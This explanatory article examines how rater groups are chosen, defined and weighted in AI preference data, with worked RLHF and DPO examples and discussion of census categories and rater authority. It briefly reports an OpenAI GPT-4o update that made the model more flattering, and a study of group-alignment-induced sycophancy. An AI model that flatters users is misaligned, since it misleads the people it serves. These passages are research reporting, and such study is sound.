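# Who counts as a user group and how groups are weighted in AI preference data

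## Where groups enter preference data

Preference data record which of several AI responses a person preferred. Developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, after a first stage of training on large amounts of text. The first stage gives a model knowledge and fluent language, but it doesn't settle whether the model should answer briefly or at length, bluntly or gently, with or without a warning. Preference data steer the model towards answers that people like. The people who give these preferences are called raters, and also annotators, labelers or evaluators.

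Raters disagree, and on many questions they would still disagree however carefully they rated. A model that learns from all of them learns a compromise between their views, which depends on who the raters were and how much weight each of them had. A user group is a set of people treated as one unit when sampling, weighting or evaluating this data, such as the raters from one country or women over 60.

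### From a choice to a training signal

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) records conversations between 21 language models and people born in 75 countries. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes one conversation in which a participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second answer. For training, this exchange becomes a question, a preferred response and a rejected one.

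To learn from thousands of such records, developers need a number for each response. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a score r, called its reward, and ties the rater's choice to the gap between two rewards:

P(rater prefers A to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The formula also has no term for the rater, so each response gets the same reward whoever is judging it.

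A reward model is a model that predicts these scores. According to Liu and colleagues, developers often build one by taking a pretrained language model, removing its final layer and adding a part that outputs a single number. They then adjust it to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is close to zero when the reward model scores the preferred response much higher than the other, and large when it ranks the two in the wrong order. In the last stage, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

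Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. Write π(y) for the probability that the language model gives response y, and π_ref(y) for the same probability in the starting model. For any set of rewards, the best possible model under the penalty is already known: π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Solving this for the reward gives β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so drops out of the gap. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula yields a loss that contains only the language model itself:

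loss = −log σ( β log[π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, most strongly when the model had ranked the two in the wrong order. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, classifies DPO and the methods derived from it as "direct alignment algorithms".

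Both routes are in current use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model, while *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model for research and other work, includes stages of DPO. Anyone who borrows a reward model also adopts the mix of preferences it was trained on. Otherwise, the choice of route matters little for how groups are weighted, since both routes average a loss over comparisons, and that average gives some people more weight than others.

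*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rater's click often does not record a preference, although the pipeline assumes it does. People answer without having a view or form one on the spot, and one rater may read "helpful" as informative where another reads it as emotionally supportive. Removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Raters can also choose only among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) sampled sets of four responses in the ordinary way from 21 models, and on average only 15% of the sets contained any response that leaned towards traditional values. Preference data may therefore miss a real difference between groups entirely, and the differences it does show may partly come from how each group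 read the question.

### Three regions and one pair of responses

Suppose that 1,000 people from three regions each choose between the same two responses, A and B.

| Region | People | Share preferring A | People preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 700 | 60% | 420 |
| East | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| West | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 51% | 510 |

With a single pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) equals the share of comparisons that A wins. Pooling all 1,000 choices therefore gives a reward gap of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, which is close to indifference and doesn't match the preferences of any region. If each region were fitted separately, the gap would be 0.41 in favor of A in the North and 0.85 in favor of B in the East and the West.

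The last stage of training can magnify a gap of 0.04. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) trained models on PRISM with β = 0.1. At that value, if the starting model gives only A or B, each half the time, and 51% of people prefer A, the ideal result of training gives A about 1.5 times as often as B (the ratio 0.51/0.49 to the tenth power), or in 60% of answers. If 49% prefer A, it gives A in 40% of answers. A small change in who is counted can therefore change the model's behavior considerably.

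*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when there are more than two responses, pooled Bradley-Terry training aggregates raters by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. Pooled training is in effect an election, so it matters how many votes each group gets.

### What makes a set of groups usable

North, East and West form a partition, meaning that each person belongs to exactly one of them, which allows the parts to add up to the whole. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) expresses the overall distribution of answers as a sum over groups, with each group's answers multiplied by its share of the population. In the example, the sum is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.51.

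When groups overlap, their sizes add up to more than the number of people. Suppose a quarter of the people in each of the three regions are over 60, and "over 60" is added as a fourth group. The four groups now have 1,250 members in total, although there are only 1,000 people, because everyone over 60 is counted twice. This mistake is easy to make with real raters, since each has a country, an age, a gender and perhaps a religion. Groups can also leave people out. PRISM's participants could answer "Prefer not to say" to any demographic question, so a partition by age needs a group for those who gave that answer.

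One fix is to cross the attributes. Three regions and two age bands make six groups, and each person is again in exactly one. A group defined by two or more attributes together, such as women over 60 in Brazil, is called an intersectional group. Crossing reveals differences that single attributes hide, but the groups shrink quickly. The West, for example, has only 25 people over 60. Their preferences also can't be inferred from the regional figure, because the 30 people in the West who prefer A might include all 25 of them or none.

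### Every dataset has weights

Given a partition, the loss for training on several groups takes a general form:

L = Σ_g W_g × L_g

L_g is the mean loss over the comparisons from group g. W_g is the weight of the group as a whole, and the weights add up to 1. Population-proportional weighting sets W_g to the group's share of the population, and equal-per-group weighting gives each group the same W_g.

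In ordinary training, the developer averages the loss over all N comparisons without setting W_g. If n_g of those comparisons came from group g, this average equals the formula above with W_g = n_g/N, so each group is weighted by its share of the comparisons.

When each of the 1,000 people answers once, each region's weight equals its share of the people (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1), and A wins 51% of the comparisons. If everyone in the East instead answers five comparisons of the same kind while the others still answer one, and the percentages in each region stay the same, there are 1,800 comparisons. Of these, 1,000 come from the East, so its weight rises from 0.20 to 0.56. A wins 420 + 300 + 30 = 750 comparisons, or 42%. The reward gap moves from 0.04 in favor of A to 0.34 in favor of B, although the people and their preferences are the same. Under the same assumptions as before, the trained model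 would now give A in about 3% of its answers. A smaller increase would also change the winner, since A and B tie when the East contributes 250 comparisons instead of 200, and B wins with any more than that.

Actual volumes can be at least this uneven. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked one of two responses at each turn. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data, and the researchers gave all comparisons equal weight in training. Zhang and colleagues spread the work for their Community Alignment dataset over 3,603 people in five countries, but the median person completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

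PRISM has less of this problem because it asked each participant for six conversations. In the version that Sana and colleagues prepared, the subset meant to represent the United States makes up 16.5% of the raters and supplied 16.5% of the comparisons. But the way participants scored responses still affected how much weight each group received. Participants scored up to four responses on a slider, and Sana and colleagues turned every pair of unequal scores into a comparison, so four different scores made six comparisons and four identical scores made none. The dataset's 27,172 exchanges became 57,750 comparisons, and a group whose members gave different scores gained weight over one whose members often gave ties. Averaging within each rater before combining raters removes this effect.

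### Recruitment, weights, objective, evaluation

Groups enter the process at four points. Recruitment comes first because no later step, including weighting, can add the views of people who were never asked. PRISM (Kirk et al.) recruited census-matched samples in the United Kingdom and the United States, the only countries where its recruiting platform offered them, and acknowledges that this tilts the dataset as a whole towards two Western nations. In Community Alignment, 1,192 raters live in India and 505 in France. If each rater contributed the same number of judgments, India would have 2.4 times the weight of France without anyone having chosen that ratio.

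Weighting is the second point where groups enter preference data. A developer can set weights for each group or rater to partly correct for the effects of recruitment and volume. Weights can also shift by accident when a developer adds a new source of feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the existing reward signals. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check, and it began withdrawing the update three days after completing the launch. Those signals were not groups of people, but adding feedback from a new group can reduce the relative weight of existing groups in the same way. Clicks also give more weight to people who click often than to people who rarely do, unless someone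 corrects for it.

The third point is the training objective, which combines the groups' losses into one quantity to minimize. This is commonly a sum with fixed weights. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) argues that training on the average tends to favor the majority group. It instead uses a worst-group objective, in which the weights W_g shift during training towards the groups with the highest losses. It also adds the group's name to the prompt, which lets one model answer different groups differently.

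The last stage is evaluation, where a single overall score can hide differences between groups. A reward model that ranks A above B agrees with 51% of the 1,000 people, but with 60% in the North and 30% in the East and the West. Wu and Bodhwani give a more extreme example with two groups of equal weight. In the first group 80% of people prefer option A, and in the second 20% do, but a model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Its overall prediction of 50% is correct even though its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

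## Choosing the population the data should speak for

A sample is representative when its make-up matches that of a larger population, so the word has no clear meaning unless the developer names that population. Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 raters, 216 of them in the United States and 72 in India. Those shares match the two countries' shares of the use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2025. Compared with the world's population, however, the pool has five times the share of Americans and well under half the share of Indians.

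### Residents, users, people affected, everyone

The residents of one country are the easiest population to sample well, because a census gives their number, ages and regions. This choice leaves out everyone abroad, and a survey conducted only in the majority language also leaves out residents who don't speak it. A national sample does include people who never use the product, and their views can differ sharply from those of users. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026), an essay on a workshop at UC Berkeley, describes polls in which Claude users and AI experts were generally positive about AI, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

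Current users know the product best, and the developer already has records of them, but choosing them leaves out people who have never tried the product and people who gave it up, who may have had the most to complain about. Published user counts can also be incomplete. The figures in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) omit users under 18 and countries where ChatGPT doesn't operate. They also show that more than half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, so a pool of English speakers would be a poor sample even of current users.

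The user population also changes quickly. Khandelwal (2026) reports in *How do Indians use ChatGPT?* that people aged 18 to 24 accounted for more than 52% of ChatGPT use in India in July 2024, and people aged 45 and over for 4%. The gap between the youngest group and every other age group has since narrowed. Preferences collected from Indian users in 2024 therefore come from a younger population than the one using ChatGPT now.

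Some people are affected by a model without using it, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer screens with AI. *How public involvement can improve the science of AI* notes that affected people have demanded to take part when others evaluate these systems. But no list of them exists, and who belongs on it would depend on how people use the model, which the developer may not know when it collects the ratings. In practice, the collector has to name groups, such as applicants or patients, and leaves out any that nobody thought of.

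Defining the population as "all people" nominally excludes no one, but online raters can only be drawn from people with internet access. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 2 billion people, or 24% of the world, are offline. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports the agency's breakdown: 93% of people use the internet in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, while 82% use it in cities and 63% in rural areas. If online raters in a low-income country stand for all its residents, each represents about three people, two of whom are offline and may have different preferences. Children under 15 also make up 24% of the world's population, according to the age tables in *Population Pyramids for the World and 195 Countries*, but some of them are offline too, so the two shares can't be added.

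Claims about the whole world can rest on small samples. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which gathers public views on AI, published a 2026 survey under the heading "What the World Wants from AI Wealth". The survey covered 1,041 people in 64 countries, an average of about 16 per country. A sample of that size could give a rough average for the world if it were representative of the world's population, but the number of countries doesn't show that it is.

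### How far a country's share moves

The table compares each country's share of the world's population, from Worldometer, with its share of Claude use. The usage figure for the United States comes from Anthropic, and the others come from *Where people use Claude AI the most* (Wanyoike, 2026), which uses the same data.

| Country | Share of world population, 2026 | Share of Claude use, 2025 | Use share ÷ population share |
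|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.8% | 7.2% | 0.4 |
| United States | 4.2% | 21.6% | 5.1 |
| Brazil | 2.6% | 3.7% | 1.4 |
| Japan | 1.5% | 3.7% | 2.5 |

India has about four times as many people as the United States, but the United States has three times as much Claude use as India. Suppose 60% of Americans and 40% of Indians prefer response A to response B. If only these two countries are pooled, A gets 44% when they are weighted by population and 55% when they are weighted by Claude use, so which response wins depends on the population chosen.

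The weights differ again for another product. In February 2026 India had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or 12.5%, second to the United States, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. By November it ranked first, according to an OpenAI executive cited in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). These figures count people, whereas Anthropic's count conversations, which gives heavy users more weight. A collector who chooses "our users" as the population still has to specify whether to count people or conversations.

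Reweighting can make a sample of users more like the general population, but only to a limited extent. Anthropic (2026) publishes an index of each country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age population. Denmark scored 2.1 in the January 2026 edition, and India scored 0.28 in the March edition, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage* (2026). Dividing each comparison's weight by its country's index would make the country totals match the working-age population, but an Indian comparison would then count 7.5 times as much as a Danish one.

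Weighting Indian users by India's population would let software workers in a few cities speak for hundreds of millions of people who have never used Claude. A brief on India by Anthropic found that Maharashtra, Tamil Nadu, Karnataka and Delhi accounted for over half of the country's Claude use in November 2025, and that software made up 45% of the tasks, the highest share of any country. The gap between countries isn't narrowing either. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that the top 20 countries' share of per-capita use had risen from 45% to 48%.

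### What the raters are there to contribute

The right population depends on why the developer is collecting preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, which it calls extension, evidence and authority. Each role implies something different about who should be in the pool.

Under the extension model, raters stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. A good rater answers as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any answer they dislike. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. Its developers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened out most applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Under this model, a skewed pool is harmless, and designers should expect the pool to resemble them. The exception is when designers want to follow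 the community's judgment, because the raters must then be able to track that judgment.

Under the evidence model, raters tell the designers something they don't already know, and a skewed pool can give them a wrong answer. The kind of error depends on what the evidence is about. If the question is what a community thinks, such as whether people find a word offensive, the collector is running a poll and needs a pool that mirrors the community. In the three-region example, 51% of all 1,000 people preferred A, against 60% in the North. A pool drawn only from the North would overstate support for A by nine points, and asking all 700 Northerners instead of 70 would reduce the random error but leave that gap. Coyne thinks such a pool can also wrong the groups it omits, much as leaving them out of politics or art does.

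If the evidence is about a fact, such as whether a stated dose of medicine is correct, the pool of raters doesn't need to match the population. A pool of only pharmacists would judge the dose better than a representative one. But Coyne argues that for harms the pool needs diversity, meaning a wide range of relevant differences, because people often can't foresee how a decision will hurt someone in a different position.

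Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes, shows why the choice of raters matters. If each of 101 raters independently has a 60% chance of recognizing a harmful response, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because the pool lacks the people the response would hurt, the majority is right about 2% of the time. In that case, recruiting more raters of the same kind makes the majority even less likely to be right.

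Under the authority model, the raters' verdict counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions give the developer a reason to act even if it disagrees. A single rater lacks this authority, but Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to be bound by their decisions. A skewed pool therefore wrongs the people it leaves out, because nobody elected the raters and they can claim to decide for others only if they were fairly selected.

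A skewed pool may happen to give the same answer that a fair one would have given. The skew then does no harm if the data are treated only as evidence, but if they are treated as an exercise of authority, the people left out still had no say. Coyne adds that small minorities may deserve some influence even where their numbers would not earn them a seat, which is one of the arguments for giving groups equal weight.

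Coyne advises developers to choose the raters' role separately for each kind of question instead of once for the whole dataset. He would leave tone to the designers, who have a right to decide how their product sounds. He would treat ratings of offensiveness as evidence of what a community finds offensive, and ratings of factual accuracy as evidence of what is true. Questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree can go to the designers or to a representative body, and he prefers a representative body for political controversies. A single project may therefore need several populations and different quality checks. Removing raters who disagree with the majority makes sense when raters are copying the designers, but it distorts the result when they represent the public.

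### Can raters hold authority?

Authority is the hardest of these roles to defend, and Coyne answers several objections to it. One is that the word may sound too grand for people clicking through comparisons. He replies that he means only the standing to give others somewhat binding reasons, which doesn't require issuing commands. Another is that raters usually judge whether a response is harmful or helpful, which looks like reporting a belief rather than exercising authority. Coyne answers that many cases are so open that the rater's judgment settles them, especially when the instructions ask only which response the rater prefers.

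A more serious objection is that the developer hires the raters, writes their instructions and decides how to combine their answers. Coyne points out that governments set up independent agencies and then stay out of their decisions, and that a developer could do the same. But he concedes that explicit consent is rare, and jury learning, one of his own examples of the authority model, falls short of that model. In this 2022 method, the practitioner chooses which groups sit on a simulated jury and in what proportions. When the developer allocates the seats, the jury looks more like an extension of the developer than an independent body. A consultation whose results the developer may accept or reject, such as OpenAI's 2025 study of public input, is better described as evidence.

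Legislators and jurors also argue before they decide, whereas raters usually work alone. *Experimental Publics*, a paper on events where members of the public test AI systems for faults, distinguishes instrumental feedback, which serves the developer's purposes, from deliberative feedback. Ordinary preference data are almost entirely instrumental. This weakens the comparison with a legislature more than the comparison with a referendum, where people also vote alone.

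Coyne also doesn't settle who belongs to the community. One of his examples of a question for authority is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. American residents have an obvious claim to decide that, but ChatGPT now has more users in India than in the United States, as Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirmed in NDTV Profit's *What Makes India ChatGPT's Biggest Market?* Coyne draws on arguments for choosing legislators by lot, which start from a state with known citizens. A product sold around the world has no citizens, so its developer has to choose a community and defend that choice.

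### Who "the public" turns out to be

Dai encounters the same difficulty in pursuing a practical goal. She wants public feedback to influence how developers evaluate AI, because they and everyone else have different beliefs and priorities. But she argues that the choice of public also affects which concerns matter and how to interpret people's views, and she discusses several groups that researchers treat as "the public".

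One population the data could represent is users. Dai studied people who post on a ChatGPT forum to learn about ChatGPT's users, and she calls this "a very particular choice" of public. Records of real use show what people do when no researcher is directing them, but not why they asked or what happened afterwards.

Another possible population is study participants and poll respondents. Researchers can ask them exactly what they want to know, but the setting is artificial. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that nobody at the workshop was sure how this affects who takes part. She would trust polls for a coarse judgment of the public mood but advises against reading more than one significant figure into them, which would make a 51–49 split between two responses a tie.

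The last population is anyone who wants to report something. These people come forward on their own instead of waiting for a researcher to recruit them. In Coyne's terms, their reports can be excellent evidence that a harm exists, since one well-documented case may be enough. They are poor evidence of how common the harm is, because nobody knows how many people had the same experience and didn't report it. The volunteers also have no claim to authority, since they selected themselves.

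### The level at which a claim holds

After choosing a population, researchers still have to decide how finely to divide it when judging success. Wu and Bodhwani use the term "human reference" for the people whose judgments define success, and they sort human references into three classes. An aggregate population is any defined population taken as a whole, such as the world or a single country. The country or region class applies only when a study uses geography to condition or compare results. A subgroup is a part of a population defined by one or more social or demographic attributes.

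One survey can support several kinds of claims. A sample of Brazilian adults supports claims about Brazilian adults as a whole. It also supports a comparison between countries if there is a similar sample from Japan, and claims about Brazilian women over 60 if it includes enough of them.

Researchers have not covered these levels evenly. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 stated both an objective and a human reference clearly enough to classify. Some fell under several headings, so there were 17 entries for countries and regions, 14 for subgroups and 7 for aggregate populations. None tested whether a model covers the range of views held within a country or a subgroup.

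### Putting it in writing

A collector should define the population in writing before recruiting anyone, because afterwards it is tempting to define it as whoever turned up. The disclosure in a report by Anthropic (June 2026) is a good model for the wording, although it accompanies finished results. It states that the survey of Claude users is "not representative of the general population", that some users may have been more likely than others to respond, and that the analysis excludes infrequent users. It also shows how skewed the sample is, with about 30% of respondents working in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of employed Americans.

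A statement written in advance also has to give the purpose, since the purpose determines whether a skew matters. For an invented project on offensive language in Brazil, it might read:

> We want to estimate what adults living in Brazil find offensive in a chatbot's answers. The raters give us evidence about community standards but do not decide our policy. The population is all residents aged 18 and over on 1 January 2027, whether or not they use AI, and each person counts once, however many answers they rate. We will take population figures from the census and interview people without internet access in person. We leave out children, Brazilians abroad and residents who speak no Portuguese, and we make no claims about them. We will report results for the whole country and each of its five regions, but not for smaller groups. We will not remove raters for disagreeing with us or with one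 another.

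## Choosing the categories: country, demographics, intersections or opinions

The hypothetical Brazilian project would report its results for five regions, but it could also divide the same adults by age, religion, both together, or their answers to earlier questions. A useful group meets two criteria, though few categories do well on both. Its members should have preferences more like one another's than like outsiders', since otherwise the developer learns little from sorting people into it. The developer also needs to know how many people in the target population belong to it, because population-proportional weights depend on that number.

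### Countries

Countries are easy to count, and people's values differ between them. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict a person's country from their answers to an international survey that covers matters such as family, work and whether bribery is justifiable. They used answers from 500 people, 100 each in India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The classifier was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

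A survey by Zhang and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. The 15,000 participants, from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, chose among chatbot responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing. The researchers picked responses that differed on two scales, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) to self-expression. They scored each participant on both. In every country, scores were most common near the middle, but a substantial share of people fell into each of the four corners, such as traditional and self-expressive. The two scales accounted for no significant variation between countries on these prompts, although social scientists had derived them from a worldwide survey of values as the main dimensions of difference.

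Both results can be true, partly because a classifier adds up many weak clues. Suppose that 60% of people in one country answer yes to each of 41 unrelated questions, and 40% of people in another country do. A single answer identifies a person's country 60% of the time, while the majority of a person's 41 answers identifies it about 90% of the time. Yet on each question, 40% of people in each country give the answer that is more common in the other. A reward model predicts choices one comparison at a time, so knowing the rater's country would improve each guess only a little.

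Asking people whether men have more right to a job than women brings out their values directly, whereas a choice between two travel itineraries may hardly involve them. Country is therefore likely to be a better category for prompts about contested values than for most of what people ask a chatbot.

Training by country has some effect. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to turn the survey answers into artificial comparisons, and trained a separate model for each country on them. Evaluators then compared a response from their country's model with one from the original model and chose the one more typical of values in their country. They picked the country's model 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the difference in Brazil was not statistically significant. But a response that is typical of a country may not be the one a given resident wants. Agarwal and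 colleagues warn that a model that defaults to the typical values of a user's country risks stereotyping, and Zhang's survey suggests that it would misjudge a great many people.

### Demographic lists and the people who write them

Age, gender, education and ethnicity divide people within a country, and a census usually supplies the counts. A census counts only the groups on its list of categories, so unlisted groups do not appear in the data.

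The race and ethnicity categories in US federal surveys are an example of this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026), the 1977 standard listed four races and had a separate question about Hispanic origin. It placed people of mixed background in whichever category best matched how their community saw them. A 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method and separated Pacific Islanders from Asians. Under both versions, the government classified people of Lebanese, Iranian or Egyptian origin as White.

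In 2024 the government revised the standard again, merging the two questions into one and adding the category "Middle Eastern or North African" (MENA). The Census Bureau had tested such a box in 2015, and Pew Research Center's *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (2026) reports the results. Of the respondents who saw the box and whose origins fell under the bureau's definition, 76% chose it. The figure was 99% for people of Yemeni origin, 69% for Lebanese and 39% for Israeli. On a form without the box, all of them are counted in a much larger group, so a developer who uses that form can't give MENA raters a weight and won't notice if they consistently disagree with other raters recorded as White.

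The main federal surveys do not yet use the new category. Texas Public Radio's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that agencies now have until September 2029 to adopt it, and that in May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new question in the 2027 edition of its largest survey. In September the administration proposed leaving race and ethnicity out of the 2030 census. San Diego County, by contrast, added a MENA category to its documents in 2024, and a 2025 California law requires state and local agencies to include one, though KPBS's *Advocates urge El Cajon to support more accurate counting* (2026) notes that implementation is years away. The same person can therefore be recorded as Middle Eastern on a county form and White on a federal one.

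Developers can add a MENA box to their own forms without waiting for the government, but they would then need to know how large the group is. Pew Research Center estimates it at 3.1 million people by ancestry alone. Adding people born in the region brings the total to 3.7 million, and adding those who speak one of its languages at home brings it to 4.2 million. The total reaches 5.2 million when it also includes people identified by their answers to the race question and descendants who live with a MENA parent or grandparent. These estimates range from 0.9% to 1.5% of the US population, or about 9 to 15 people in a representative panel of 1,000 Americans. Under population-proportional weighting, the broadest definition gives the group about 1.7 times the weight of the narrowest.

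Self-description lets people write their own answer instead of choosing from a fixed list. It can reveal groups that a list's author never considered, but it counts only people who volunteer the information. The 2020 census let people who ticked "White" write in an origin, and about 3.5 million reported a Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) background. Pew thinks this figure is too low because it leaves out anyone who left the space blank. The form also gave "Lebanese" and "Egyptian" as examples, which may have prompted some people more than others.

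Someone still has to sort written answers into a list of categories, which people may define differently, before anyone can weight them. The Census Bureau, for instance, leaves Turkey, Armenia and Sudan out of its MENA category, while many analysts include them. If the collector keeps the original wording, later researchers can at least sort the answers differently.

The 2024 standard also makes it harder to divide people into groups that don't overlap, because OMB (2024), the White House office responsible for it, encourages people to choose as many options as apply to them. In the 2020 census, 33.8 million people identified with more than one race, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Under Trump, census eyes sweeping plan to omit immigrants, race data* (2026). A developer can create one group for everyone with several answers, create a group for each combination, or divide each person's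 weight among the boxes they ticked. A single multiracial group is the simplest option, but it lumps together people who may have nothing in common except that they ticked more than one box.

### Collapsed and discarded

A survey may collect detailed information about people whom researchers then analyse in broad groups. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer as particular groups of Americans would, to see whether this also made the models more inclined to flatter and agree. Using existing Pew surveys, they built 13 groups from five attributes: political leaning, gender, education, income and marital status.

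The analysis reduced six education levels, five income bands and six marital statuses to three categories each, with divorced, separated and widowed people in one category. It grouped independents who leaned towards a party with that party, and excluded those who had no lean or refused to say from the political comparison. The gender question offered only "male" and "female", and the analysis left out anyone with no recorded answer.

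Zhao and colleagues wanted every group to have enough respondents on each question for its most common answer to be stable, so they set the minimum at just over 30. Small categories can't meet that minimum, and the people this excludes aren't a random selection. Americans who lean towards neither party probably have different views on politics from committed partisans, and a model trained on the two remaining groups learns nothing from them. The researchers acknowledge this in their limitations, and add that their method also discards disagreement inside each group, because it treats the most common answer as the group's preference and rejects every other answer, including those that a large minority gave.

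### What a demographic label predicts

The same study gives a rough idea of which attributes separate people's opinions. Of the 1,065 survey questions available for training, it kept for each attribute only those on which at least two groups had different most common answers.

| Attribute | Groups | Questions on which the most common answers differ | Share of 1,065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | 2 | 939 | 88% |
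| Education | 3 | 758 | 71% |
| Income | 3 | 648 | 61% |
| Marital status | 3 | 645 | 61% |
| Gender | 2 | 450 | 42% |

Answers differ most by political leaning, by far, even though three groups have more chances to differ than two. Political leaning is also the attribute closest to being an opinion itself. Answers differ least by gender, with men and women giving the same most common answer to more than half of the questions.

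These shares overstate how well a developer can predict one person's answer from a label. If 51% of men and 49% of women answer yes to a yes-or-no question, the most common answer differs between the two groups, but knowing someone's gender barely helps predict their answer. Another limitation is that the questions come from opinion polls, and people may divide along other lines when they judge a chatbot's responses.

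A better test is whether a model can learn a group's views and apply them to new questions. Zhao and colleagues tested models on questions that were left out of training and on which groups disagreed. Models trained with DPO on a group's own answers picked that group's most common answer 40.6% of the time, compared with 28.0% for models trained on another group's answers and 29.1% for untrained models. The groups therefore have distinct views that carry over from one question to another, but even models trained on a group's own answers picked its most common answer less than half the time.

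Simply naming the group did much less. When the researchers told an untrained model the user's group, the corresponding figures were 30.2% and 28.2%. Agarwal and colleagues found something similar for countries when they measured the distance between a model's answers and published profiles of five national cultures. Telling the model the user's country reduced this distance by only 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not significant. Training on comparisons built from real survey answers reduced it by 15.7% to 27.7%. Both results concern how models use a label, and a model may fail to use information that the label contains. Still, they give developers a reason to collect preferences from members of a group instead of assuming that a model can predict them.

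### Agreement inside and outside a group

An older study measured directly whether a group hangs together. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, compared how much raters agree with members of their own group and how much they agree with everyone else. For agreement within a group they used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. A related measure captures how much members agree with outsiders. The group association index is alpha among the group's members divided by this second measure. It is above 1 when members agree more with one another than with outsiders. A value below 1 suggests that the category has combined people who don't belong together.

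To test whether a result could be luck, the researchers randomly shuffled the raters' demographic profiles many times and recalculated the score each time. If the result isn't luck, the group's actual score should be higher or lower than nearly all the shuffled scores.

They applied the method to 104 American raters who had each judged whether the same 350 chatbot conversations were safe. Age and gender made no significant difference on their own. Among racial groups, only Latino raters had an index significantly different from 1, at 1.14. The results differed when race was combined with gender, as a selection shows.

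| Raters | Number | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

White men look like a group, largely because they chose "safe" almost three times as often as "unsafe", but White raters as a whole don't. White women agreed more with raters outside their group than with one another. A developer who tested race and gender separately would have missed this pattern and concluded that gender was irrelevant to safety ratings.

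These results should be read with caution because there were few raters. The index for White men is the only one among these combinations that stayed significant after a correction for testing many groups at once, and it is based on nine people. Agreement was also low in every combination, reaching only 0.238 among Latina women, the most cohesive, so most of the disagreement is between individuals in the same group.

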